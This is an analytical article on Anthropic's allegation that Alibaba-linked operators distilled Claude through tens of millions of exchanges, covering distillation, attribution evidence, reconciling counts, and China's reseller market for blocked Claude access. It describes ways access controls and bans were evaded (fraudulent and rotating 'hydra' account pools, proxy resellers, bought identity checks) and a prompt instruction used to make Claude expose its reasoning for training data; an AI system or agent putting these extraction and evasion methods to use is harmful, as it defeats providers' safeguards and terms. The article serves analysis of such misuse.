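# The alleged extraction of Claude's abilities through 28.8 million queries, and whether it went undetected

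## What the July 2026 column claimed, and the background needed to judge it

"28.8 Million Queries: The AI Heist That Tripped No Alarms" is an opinion column by Joseph Hoefer, who works for a Washington lobbying firm. RealClearWire, a service that supplies articles to other publications, distributed it on July 10, 2026, and the newspaper *The Epoch Times* ran it three days later. The column is about an accusation that Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, made in a letter to two US senators. Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and technology group, had used fake accounts to collect huge numbers of Claude's answers for distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another.

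Hoefer worked from press accounts of the letter. In *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Freifeld (2026) reported for the news agency Reuters that Anthropic had addressed the letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, ahead of a hearing on AI. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. (An exchange is one request to a model and its reply; Hoefer calls these "queries".) The column also links to a report by the broadcaster CNBC, summarised by Quartz (2026), that includes Anthropic's description of the campaign as "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date". Readers of the column are therefore getting Hoefer's account of press reports about a letter in which Anthropic summarises its own records. Anthropic is also an interested party, since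 Alibaba competes with it.

Hoefer makes his living from companies that want a say in AI rules, and his column ends by asking Congress for such rules. He is a principal and the chief AI officer at Monument Advocacy, whose clients include Amazon, the consulting firm Accenture and the driverless-car company Waymo, according to Oprysko (2026), *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, in Bloomberg Law. His contributor's biography, Tech Policy Press' *Joseph Hoefer*, describes him as a government relations strategist who advises clients on AI regulation. A filing in the lobbying database of the news organisation ProPublica lists him among the people who lobbied for the Enterprise Cloud Coalition in 2024, on matters such as the movement of data across borders. Amazon is the most relevant client because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells Claude to its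 own cloud customers. The client list does not show that any client wanted the column written, and the argument should be judged on its merits in any case.

### The argument, and where each part of it comes from

Hoefer says that nobody broke in and that the operators signed up and asked Claude questions, as customers do. The first claim is consistent with Freifeld's reporting, which describes no intrusion into Anthropic's computers. But "signed up" is milder than Anthropic's allegation of fraudulent accounts, its term for accounts that somebody opens or uses under a false identity, or with stolen payment details or credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), an earlier post about three other Chinese companies, describes AI developers getting in through proxy resellers, which pass customers' requests to a model through accounts the resellers control. If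 the operators in the Alibaba case did the same, they may have opened few of the accounts themselves.

Hoefer then argues for the claim in his title, that no alarm tripped, by saying that the system detected nothing wrong. This is his inference, and it is the least supported statement in the column. Freifeld's story contains nothing about alarms, or about when or how Anthropic noticed the traffic. The campaign ran for six weeks and reached tens of millions of exchanges, but its length doesn't show that it went undetected. We would also expect a long campaign if alarms did ring and Anthropic closed accounts one by one while new ones replaced them. Anthropic had already described this pattern in February, along with the detection systems it had built.

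Hoefer also contends in the column that US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China cannot stop copying that happens through a public service. This is right as far as it goes, since export rules for hardware do not control who can send questions to Claude. But in February, Anthropic drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same kind of events. It argued that extraction at scale itself requires advanced chips, so restricting them limits both ordinary training and the volume of distillation. It also argued that people who cite Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed are misreading that progress, because a significant part of it came from American models.

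Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, and company and government documents for a story that The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Their findings partly support both sides, because they write that widespread distillation could undercut the chip controls but cannot remove the need for advanced computing power. So the dispute is about how much computing power a developer still needs once it can train on answers from someone else's model. That is an empirical question, and Hoefer's observation about public services does not help answer it.

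He concludes that Congress should make it easier for companies to share threat signals (traces, such as a shared payment method, that one company could use to warn another about a set of accounts) and should penalise offenders. Neither idea was new in July. Anthropic had endorsed sharing threat intelligence in the letter. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which the column also links to, recounts that a House committee had advanced a bill with sanctions in April. The proposals also fit what Hoefer had predicted earlier in the year in Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, that Congress would have little interest in sweeping AI laws before the midterm elections and would prefer "targeted action that plays well back home".

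Hoefer also misdates Anthropic's disclosure, placing it "last week". The letter is dated June 10, a month before the column came out, and Freifeld's story appeared on June 24, sixteen days before the column. "Last week" would fit a draft written around the start of July and never updated. The error doesn't affect the argument, but a reader who took the phrase literally would look for a second disclosure in early July.

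### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The student may be much smaller than the teacher, but it doesn't have to be.

Suppose a developer wants a student that is better at programming. The developer asks the teacher for a Python function that returns the second-largest number in a list, ignoring repeats. The teacher replies:

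```
def second_largest(numbers):
    distinct = sorted(set(numbers))
    return distinct[-2] if len(distinct) > 1 else None
```

An ordinary customer pastes the function into a program and moves on. A developer doing distillation stores the request and the reply together as a training example, perhaps after running the function on a few lists to check it (given 3, 9, 9 and 5, it should return 5).

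The usual way to use such pairs is supervised fine-tuning: further training of a model on example requests paired with the replies it should give. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning adjusts the student so that the tokens of the stored reply become more probable. If $x$ is the request and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ are the tokens of the reply, training pushes down the quantity

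$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

which is large when the student finds the teacher's reply surprising and small when the student would have written much the same thing. One pair changes almost nothing. With many thousands of varied pairs the student can pick up habits that carry over to requests outside the collection, such as removing the repeats first or allowing for a list that is too short.

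A pair is more useful if it includes the teacher's reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes while working towards an answer. In the example, the trace might note that the largest number could occur twice and that sorting alone would then give the wrong result. A student that trains on the trace can learn how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself. Techzine (2026), a technology news site, explains that this is why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer show their models' reasoning in full. It is also why Anthropic complained in February that DeepSeek, one of the three Chinese companies, had been getting Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

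A published case shows how much data a small project needs. In November 2024, according to The Straits Times, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's model o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, producing 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told the Reuters reporters that this approach attracts developers short of computing power because an expensive model has to answer a hard question only once, and developers can then keep using the answer in training.

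The idea dates from 2006, when Rich Caruana and his colleagues found, in Techzine's account, that a small classification model could learn from a larger model's labels and keep much of its knowledge. Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced the language of teacher and student in 2015. Their student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to all the possible answers. If a teacher rates a photograph as 90 per cent dog, 9 per cent wolf and 1 per cent car, the student can learn that dogs look more like wolves than like cars, which it could not learn from the label "dog" alone. Claude's customers receive only the finished text, without these probabilities, so a model distilled from Claude through customer accounts gets less information from each answer than Hinton's student did.

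Thinner material can still be very useful, and companies distil all the time. Hugging Face distilled its 2019 language model DistilBERT from Google's BERT, making it 40 per cent smaller and 60 per cent faster while keeping 97 per cent of BERT's performance. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. In October 2024 OpenAI published instructions for developers who wanted to distil from its models through its own service.

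### Permission, and what the operators did not take

Distillation is routine, but AI companies object when others distil their models against their terms of use. Anthropic calls this unauthorised distillation "illicit", while OpenAI and the White House call it "adversarial". OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training a competing system without its consent. The NSA, CISA and FBI make a similar distinction in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accept that distillation is "a legitimate and useful technique" but accuse six Chinese companies of a malicious version of it.

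Ordinary use of a foreign model can be hard to tell from organised collection, since the same request could come from a customer who needs a function or a developer filling a training set. A person familiar with the discussions told the Reuters reporters that Chinese developers have themselves asked their industry regulator where the line is.

Anthropic and Techzine also disagree about how much the lack of permission matters. Anthropic argues that a student model is unlikely to inherit the safeguards that stop the teacher from helping with, say, a biological weapon, so dangerous abilities could spread without those protections. Techzine agrees that Chinese companies are breaking the terms of service and using fake accounts, but considers this mainly a problem for the vendors, at least in the short term, and has little sympathy for companies that trained their own models on the internet without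 asking. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic is concerned with what a student model might do, while Techzine is questioning who has standing to complain.

Nobody alleges that the operators took Claude itself, although Hoefer's title calls the episode a "heist". A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine its replies. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without its maker. Requests sent through customer accounts return text and give no access to the weights, Anthropic's source code or its training data. A student model trained on that text has its own weights and at best behaves like the teacher in the areas the examples covered. According to The Straits Times, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. If the accusation is true, Anthropic lost some of its lead over a competitor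 but still has its weights, code and data.

The alleged conduct involved no break-in, but it would still not be ordinary use of Claude. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security, so an Alibaba team had no regular way to become a customer. If Anthropic is right about which organisation was behind the accounts, the operators were breaking its rules from their first request, whatever they later did with the answers.

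### Chronology, February to November 2026

- February 23: Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of unauthorised distillation from Claude, weeks after OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo about DeepSeek, as Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026) recalls.
- April 22: The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act; by Anthropic's later account, the Alibaba-linked campaign begins on the same day.
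- April 23: Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accuses entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, in a memo reported by AP (2026).
- June 10: Anthropic writes to Senators Scott and Warren, five days after the period covered by its count ends.
- June 24: Reuters reports the contents of the letter.
- July 10: RealClearWire distributes Hoefer's column.
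- September 8: The NSA, CISA and the FBI publish their joint advisory, with Alibaba among the six companies they name.
- September: Anthropic publishes Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and now attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to a news story carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.
- November 17: Reuters publishes its review of Chinese documents on distillation, a day before an Asia-Pacific summit opens in Shenzhen.

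## What Anthropic's own records show

Anthropic reported more than 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba-linked campaign in its letter of June 10, and more than 151 million in its September report. Both figures come from the company's own logs, and the periods they cover overlap by about five weeks. Anthropic does not mention the smaller figure in the September report or explain how the two figures relate.

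### The letter of June 10

The full text of the letter does not seem to be public, but reporters for Reuters and Bloomberg saw copies, and several outlets have quoted sentences from it. Free Press Journal attributes the letter's allegations to Sarah Heck. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) identifies her as Anthropic's head of policy. According to Music Business Worldwide, Anthropic sent the letter the day before the Senate Banking Committee's hearing. Eastland's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*, says the letter also went to other senators and White House officials. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to give specifics.

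Anthropic dates the campaign from April 22 to June 5, 2026, and attributes it to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. It says they sought the abilities it considers Claude's most valuable, which Music Business Worldwide lists as agentic reasoning, software engineering and long-horizon tasks. Agentic reasoning means planning a job and carrying it out in steps using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A long-horizon task requires a great many steps.

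Over the 45 days, the exchanges averaged about 640,000 a day. Divided evenly among the roughly 25,000 accounts in the letter, that is about 1,150 exchanges per account for the whole period, or 26 a day. A programmer who relies on Claude could send more than that in a morning. Usage was probably much less even, since many of the accounts may have lasted only a few days.

A single job can also take many exchanges, so the number of jobs may be much smaller than 28.8 million. Suppose a developer asks Claude to repair a program that fails a test. Claude asks to see a file, and the developer's software sends it. Claude then proposes a change, and the software runs the test again and returns the result. This continues until the test passes, and each round counts as a separate exchange. If a typical job took 50 rounds (a number chosen only for illustration), 28.8 million exchanges would come to 576,000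 jobs, still far more than the 10,750 training examples in the Shanghai Jiao Tong University project. Because a refusal is also a reply, the total may include exchanges that gave the operators nothing they could use.

Some press accounts claim more than the sentences quoted from the letter. Anthropic called the campaign the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic, which Eastland paraphrases as the biggest attempt so far by a Chinese company to exploit the work of top US labs. Anthropic can check its own statement against its logs, but it would need OpenAI's and Google's records to support Eastland's version.

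Anthropic writes in its September report that every attack it found was on a generally available model and that it had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the general public could not use. That rules out Free Press Journal's account of what happened, in which the campaign's purpose was to help Qwen get at the capabilities of Mythos Preview itself. Freifeld reports instead that Anthropic described distillation as a way to speed up China's progress towards Mythos Preview's level of ability.

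Anthropic also overstated its case to officials, at least as Eastland reports it, by saying that the campaign took place after Kratsios's White House memo and in defiance of it. By Anthropic's own dates, the campaign began on April 22, a day before the memo. It therefore can't have started in defiance of the memo, though the operators may well have ignored the warning once it came.

### How Anthropic attributed the February campaigns

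The letter presents the Alibaba campaign as more of what Anthropic had already found at three other Chinese companies. In its February post, Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 13 million by MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. MiniMax accounted for nearly four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than one per cent. Anthropic gave no start or end dates for these three campaigns. The letter's total for Alibaba is about 1.7 times the three combined, but the rates cannot be compared without those dates.

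The February post is more useful on attribution, the judgement of which organisation was behind a set of accounts. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions and cited four kinds of evidence. The first two were IP addresses, which identify connections to the internet, and request metadata, such as the time of a request and the account that sent it. The third was "infrastructure indicators", which Anthropic did not define but which would normally include things like shared servers. The fourth was that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

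Anthropic had to use this evidence to work out which accounts belonged together and then who was behind them. In the DeepSeek case, the accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of traffic and kept to a coordinated timetable, as if somebody were spreading one job across them. This is good evidence of a single operation, but it doesn't identify DeepSeek. For that, Anthropic relied on request metadata, which it says led to specific researchers at the company.

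Moonshot AI's activity was harder to recognise as a single operation because its hundreds of accounts were of different types and reached Claude by different routes. Anthropic says it also identified Moonshot through metadata, which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If that is accurate, it is strong evidence, much stronger than similar traffic patterns would be. But Anthropic published none of the metadata and did not say which details matched.

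For MiniMax, Anthropic used metadata and infrastructure, and compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. It also noticed that the operators moved nearly half their traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release in the middle of the campaign. We would expect this of a developer that wants to train on the outputs of the best available model. It is weaker evidence of which developer was responsible, since plenty of ordinary customers also try a new model on the day it comes out.

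The other companies' observations are the only evidence that does not depend on Anthropic's logs, so they could have mattered most to an outside reader. But Anthropic did not name these companies or say which of the three attributions their observations supported.

The content of the requests helped to show what the operators wanted. Anthropic gave an approximation of one prompt, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but Anthropic was suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times, across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Repetition alone would be weak evidence, because a company selling a data-analysis product built on Claude also sends nearly the same instructions with every request. But such a company has no obvious reason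 to split its traffic among hundreds of accounts.

Some of DeepSeek's requests are harder to explain as anything but model training. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric. This is how a developer would use Claude to provide scores for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from ratings of its own attempts. DeepSeek also asked for versions of politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its models to steer away from banned subjects.

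The February counts and the Alibaba count are uncertain for the same reason. Anthropic described a single network of proxy resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Even if Anthropic linked an account to the right company, some of the exchanges on it may have belonged to someone else. Anthropic did not say whether it counted everything that passed through the accounts, which would make its totals too high, or only requests that resembled a known pattern, which could easily make them too low.

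### The Alibaba case in the September report

By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation from Claude since February. It gave counts for five of them, including Zhipu, which sells its GLM models abroad as Z.ai, and the electronics maker Xiaomi. The table shows these counts alongside the earlier figures. Every count is a minimum, and each daily average is the count divided by the number of days in the period.

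| Company | Source of the count | Period | Exchanges (more than) | Average a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February | not stated | 150,000 | |
| Moonshot AI | Anthropic, February | not stated | 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February | not stated | 13 million | |
| Alibaba | the letter, in Freifeld | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, September | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
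| Moonshot AI | Anthropic, September | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Anthropic, September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Anthropic, September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba is far ahead on either measure, but the rows are not strictly comparable. Anthropic did not explain why it counted DeepSeek's exchanges over two weeks and Alibaba's over three months. It may have chosen the busiest days, or the only days for which it had good data. The kind of traffic also changed. In September Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had been passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presenting Claude's answers as their own models' work, and keeping exchanges for training. The volume of such traffic depends partly on how many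 customers a company has, so DeepSeek's increase from 150,000 exchanges to 12.1 million doesn't necessarily mean that it wanted eighty times as much training data.

Anthropic labels the Alibaba case GTG-16005 and calls it the largest distillation attack it has measured. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's name for actors it has caught abusing AI. Anthropic says the operators targeted the reasoning of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Every request included the same added instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning in the visible reply before answering. Alibaba then saved the replies and converted them into examples for supervised fine-tuning.

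The reasoning Claude writes out when asked may differ from the reasoning trace that Anthropic withholds. This may not matter much to a developer building a training set, as long as the written steps lead to good answers.

The tasks were broadly those in the letter: agentic work, software engineering and long-horizon tasks. Anthropic added kernel development, which here probably means writing the low-level code that runs calculations on AI chips. It also said that Alibaba's staff had used Claude directly in their own AI research, to help build internal systems for developing models, make environments for reinforcement learning (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) and advance research into model design.

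On its busiest day, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts. That is around 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. The letter's figures gave an average of 26 per account per day. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the 25,000 accounts in the letter need not have been active at the same time, but the difference suggests that at its peak the campaign depended on a fairly small number of very busy accounts.

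The account numbers are also hard to reconcile. In September Anthropic described two main pools of fraudulent accounts. The first had nearly 5,000, and when Anthropic banned it, the traffic quickly moved to the second, whose size Anthropic did not give. If the letter's 25,000 accounts all belonged to these pools, the second must have had around 20,000. But Anthropic also found that some of the accounts were carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so some of their traffic was not Alibaba's.

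### Reconciling 28.8 million with 151 million

The letter covers April 22 to June 5, and the September count covers May to July, so both include the 36 days from May 1 to June 5. Adding the totals to get 180 million would therefore count some exchanges twice.

What follows is inference from the published numbers, since Anthropic has not explained the relation between them. At most, all of the letter's 28.8 million exchanges are also in the September total. That would require the operators to have sent nothing in April, which contradicts Anthropic's start date, but it is a convenient limit because it leaves the smallest possible gap:

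$$151 - 28.8 \approx 122 \text{ million exchanges}$$

The September count therefore includes at least about 122 million exchanges that the letter's count does not. They took place either after June 5, or between May 1 and June 5 and Anthropic left them out in June.

If all of them came after June 5, the campaign averaged

$$122 \text{ million} \div 56 \text{ days} \approx 2.2 \text{ million exchanges a day}.$$

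This average is possible because it is below the reported peak of nearly 3 million. Traffic would have had to more than triple from the letter's average and then stay at almost three quarters of its peak for eight weeks. The rise would be slightly steeper if some of the exchanges took place in April. If the operators had spread the letter's exchanges evenly over its 45 days, about 23 million would fall in May and early June, and the later average would have to be nearly 2.3 million.

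If the campaign instead ran at a constant rate from May to July, about 59 million exchanges would fall in the 36 shared days, more than twice what the letter reported for a longer period. Anthropic would have left out at least 30 million of them in June.

Anthropic may have left exchanges out because it had not noticed them, because it had noticed them but not yet connected them with Alibaba, or because it used a narrower definition in June, such as counting only requests for written-out reasoning. The last two reasons would be unremarkable. Anthropic dated the letter five days after the end of the period it covers, and tracing accounts to an organisation takes time. The instruction added to every request would also have made it fairly easy to find missed exchanges in stored traffic later.

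On the other hand, there are reasons to think the traffic really did grow. Alibaba's operators had a second pool of accounts they could use, and Anthropic's February and September figures show other Chinese companies sending much more traffic in the summer than before. The most likely explanation seems to be a mix of growth and late discovery, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

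Anthropic may also have removed some exchanges from Alibaba's total. It should have done so if it learned after June that some of the exchanges in the letter came from DeepSeek or Xiaomi through shared accounts. The September report would then include more than 122 million new exchanges.

Anthropic could resolve most of these questions by publishing daily counts from April 22 to July 31, using one definition throughout, and the dates when it attributed the main groups of accounts to Alibaba. Even the date of the peak would help. A single day of nearly 3 million exchanges before June 5 would account for about a tenth of the letter's total, and several such days in a row would be hard to reconcile with that total unless Anthropic had missed much of the activity.

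It would also need a definition of what it counts. Anthropic gives the 151 million as the scale of "distillation attacks", which seems to exclude Alibaba's use of Claude in its own research. The Zhipu case casts some doubt on that reading. Anthropic reported that, over ten days in June, 770,609 exchanges passed through one tool that Zhipu used to clean up captured reasoning, and it attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in all. Its headline figure for Zhipu's distillation, 3.4 million over 17 days, looks like a continuation of the larger count. If Anthropic counted Alibaba's exchanges the same way, the 151 million could include requests from engineers who wanted help with their code and didn't plan to train anything on the replies.

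### What outsiders have to take on trust

Anthropic is well placed to know the volume and timing of the traffic, because its systems record requests to Claude, if only for billing. Its records may have gaps. According to the February post, the proxy networks also used third-party cloud platforms, where another company deals with the customer, and Anthropic has not said whether its totals include those exchanges. Still, a company that charges by use is unlikely to be wrong by a large factor about how much use there was.

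Anthropic can usually read the content as well. Its September report describes material from relayed requests in some detail, including the location of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. But the report's cases on biological misuse also mention people abusing zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement under which Anthropic does not keep customers' text. Anthropic could count exchanges on such accounts without being able to go back and read them.

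"Fraudulent" is harder to assess because the word covers very different conduct. Using a stolen credit card or a key stolen from a real company harms an obvious victim. But Anthropic says the first pool in the Alibaba case used disposable email addresses and virtual cards to conceal who was behind it, and does not say that those cards were stolen. Such an account breaks Anthropic's rules if the user is in China, yet Anthropic may have received full payment. A breakdown of the 25,000 accounts would show how much of the alleged fraud was theft from third parties and how much was evasion of Anthropic's regional restrictions.

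Anthropic has also published less support for its attribution to Alibaba than for the three it made in February. It again claims high confidence, but this time it does not say that metadata led to particular researchers or matched the profiles of senior staff. It may have equally good evidence that it prefers not to reveal. It refers sometimes to "operators affiliated with Alibaba" and sometimes to "Alibaba", although the first could include a contractor or a single team acting without the company's approval. Alibaba had no comment when Bloomberg asked about the letter.

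Anthropic had reasons to draw attention to the accusation. It used the letter to ask Congress to act against its competitors, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, told Osmonbekov that the affair could make Anthropic look strategically important or could make investors doubt that it can protect its lead, and that he expected the doubt to weigh more. If he is right, Anthropic would gain little with investors by exaggerating how much a rival had taken.

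Anthropic also addressed distillation in the prospectus it filed on October 26. According to the summary in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the company warns that third parties have tried to distil its models, including through systematic queries, and that this could help competitors launch cheaper products. The summary doesn't mention Alibaba or a number of exchanges in connection with these attempts, though it does give the number of targets in a Chinese hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. A specific count in the prospectus would have been stronger evidence, because companies can be liable for false statements there. Its absence proves little, since prospectuses usually describe risks in general terms.

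Anthropic states that Alibaba used the exchanges to distil Claude's abilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. This is the hardest part to check, because a log of requests to Claude would not normally show how the responses were used later, and Anthropic does not say how it knows. It could plausibly have learned this from Alibaba's use of Claude in its own research. Engineers who ask Claude for help with a training system share their code, which may name the model and the data. Anthropic reports a similar case at SenseTime, another of the seven companies, which it says used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to start and monitor training runs.

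If Anthropic has such material on Alibaba, its claim about Qwen rests on much better evidence than a resemblance between two models' answers. Anthropic could then say which exchanges went into which version, and others could check that account against the release dates. For example, Music Business Worldwide described Qwen3.5-Omni as a current Alibaba product in June, so nothing the operators collected in July could have helped train that release.

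## How the accounts were obtained: the resale market for blocked AI models

Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts, but someone else may have opened them. Businesses in China sell access to Claude to anyone who will pay, and many of their customers have no interest in distillation. Qian (2026), a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described this trade in a profile for the newsletter ChinaTalk on May 5, two weeks into the alleged Alibaba campaign. Qian relied on public discussions among Chinese developers and informal conversations, so the profile is better evidence of how the trade works than of its size.

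### Suppliers, resellers and customers

Anthropic asks new customers for a phone number, a foreign payment card and a matching billing address. In September 2025 it also barred companies majority-owned by firms from China or another unsupported region, wherever those companies operate. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian argues that each new check has created work for people who can supply what it requires.

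Some suppliers register or buy accounts in bulk. Others provide foreign phone numbers, payment cards or people willing to pass an identity check. Proxy resellers, known in Chinese as transfer stations, use these accounts to sell access to Claude. A reseller runs a server outside China. The customer's software sends a request to that server, which forwards it to Anthropic through one of the reseller's accounts and returns Claude's reply. The customer pays in yuan, usually through Alipay or WeChat. Anthropic sees a request from the reseller's server, on an account in someone else's name.

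Few businesses do more than one or two of these jobs. If Anthropic bans a reseller's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

The customers include professors, students, tech workers, hobbyists, companies and smaller resellers. In *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers told WIRED that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed Liu Xiaopai, the founder of a small company that makes an image generator. Liu usually needs six or seven Claude Max subscriptions for his work and estimates that he has lost nearly 20 accounts to bans. Heavy traffic like his, spread over several short-lived accounts, could easily look suspicious even if he never saved a reply to train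 another model.

Large firms may also access Claude without a reseller. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, relays reports that ByteDance and Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, had used Claude through overseas entities and cloud services.

Estimates of the market's size are poor. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sell access to Claude, but its only source is one occupant. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) repeats a figure of tens of thousands of resellers nationwide without explaining where it comes from. Qian points out that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April. Many resellers running their servers there could explain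 this, but so could Singapore's many local programmers.

### How resellers can charge so little

Resellers usually charge one yuan for an amount of use that costs a dollar at Anthropic's official rates. At about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the customer pays 15 cents, a discount of 85 per cent. Qian says discounts generally range from 70 to 90 per cent. Developers call the business model "one fish, three meals" because the reseller earns money from the access, from short-changing the customer, and from the customer's data.

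Suppliers can get access cheaply in several ways. Anthropic gives $5 of free credit to new accounts on its API, the channel through which software sends requests to Claude. Suppliers register accounts in bulk to collect these credits. They also resell other people's unused allowances and exploit discounts for companies and universities.

Shared subscriptions are probably more useful to a reseller with a lot of customers. Anthropic charges a flat $200 a month for its largest Max plan, and a heavy user can get through far more than $200 worth of tokens at the pay-as-you-go rate. A reseller divides one plan among several customers. If it charges 15 cents for each dollar's worth of use, it recovers the $200 once they have together used

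$$\$200 \div 0.15 \approx \$1{,}333$$

worth of tokens at official rates, and whatever they use after that is profit.

Accounts paid for with stolen cards cost the operator almost nothing. Qian could not establish what share of the market they make up, so the profile does not show how much of the alleged fraud is theft.

#### Substituted models and inflated bills

A reseller can also save money by sending a request for an expensive model to a cheaper one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 resale services in the code behind 187 academic papers, most by researchers in places such as China where access is restricted. The team tested eight models at each of three services by comparing the replies with the characteristic answers of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed the test. For example, the model sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 at two of the services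 behaved more like a small Chinese model.

But not all of these failures are signs of cheating. In four of the eleven, the replies matched a larger or newer model from the same company, and a reseller has no obvious reason to defraud its customers that way. Zhang and colleagues also did not test Claude.

Qian cites the audit as evidence of widespread swapping and highlights its most striking result, that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google and 37 per cent through the resellers. This is a poor example of swapping, because all three services appeared to be supplying the right model in the identity test. Something else, such as changed settings, may have caused the drop.

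For *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or both from 20 services. Seven of the ten cheap services gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged official prices or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7 per cent of the time, so the link with price is suggestive but not firm. The worst service for Opus 5 gave correct answers 41 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for Anthropic's own service.

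Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same requests, and at least one charged for the extra tokens. Wu and colleagues included only English-language services that accept credit cards or PayPal, so the resellers that serve customers in China may be better or worse.

Substitution also matters for distillation. If a reseller sends a request to another model instead of Claude, Anthropic never receives it and cannot count it. If the reseller then sells its logs as Claude's answers, the buyer may be unknowingly training on the output of a cheap Chinese model.

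#### The customers' logs

Every request and reply passes through the reseller's server, and the reseller can keep a copy. Logs from programmers are especially valuable because they may contain a real problem, Claude's attempts to solve it, the results of running the code and the programmer's corrections. Several Chinese developers have said that resellers use cheap access to attract customers and make their profit from the logs.

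In May, Qian wrote that nobody had verified whether resellers were systematically collecting and selling logs, though several collections of Claude's reasoning of unclear origin were circulating online. Later in the same article, Qian says that the data "demonstrably" enters other markets, which is hard to reconcile with that. Two months later, Uren (2026) summarised the article in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, published on the website Lawfare, and presented the sale of logs as an established practice. Very low prices don't prove that resellers sell logs, because a reseller that pays with stolen cards or quietly substitutes a cheaper model can also offer 90 per cent off. Better evidence came in September, when Anthropic described a company that had bought such logs.

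### Hydra clusters and shared accounts

Anthropic introduced the term "hydra cluster" in February for a network of fraudulent accounts that spreads its traffic across Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude. The name refers to the monster in Greek myth whose heads grew back, because new accounts replace the ones Anthropic removes. The network of more than 20,000 accounts was a hydra cluster.

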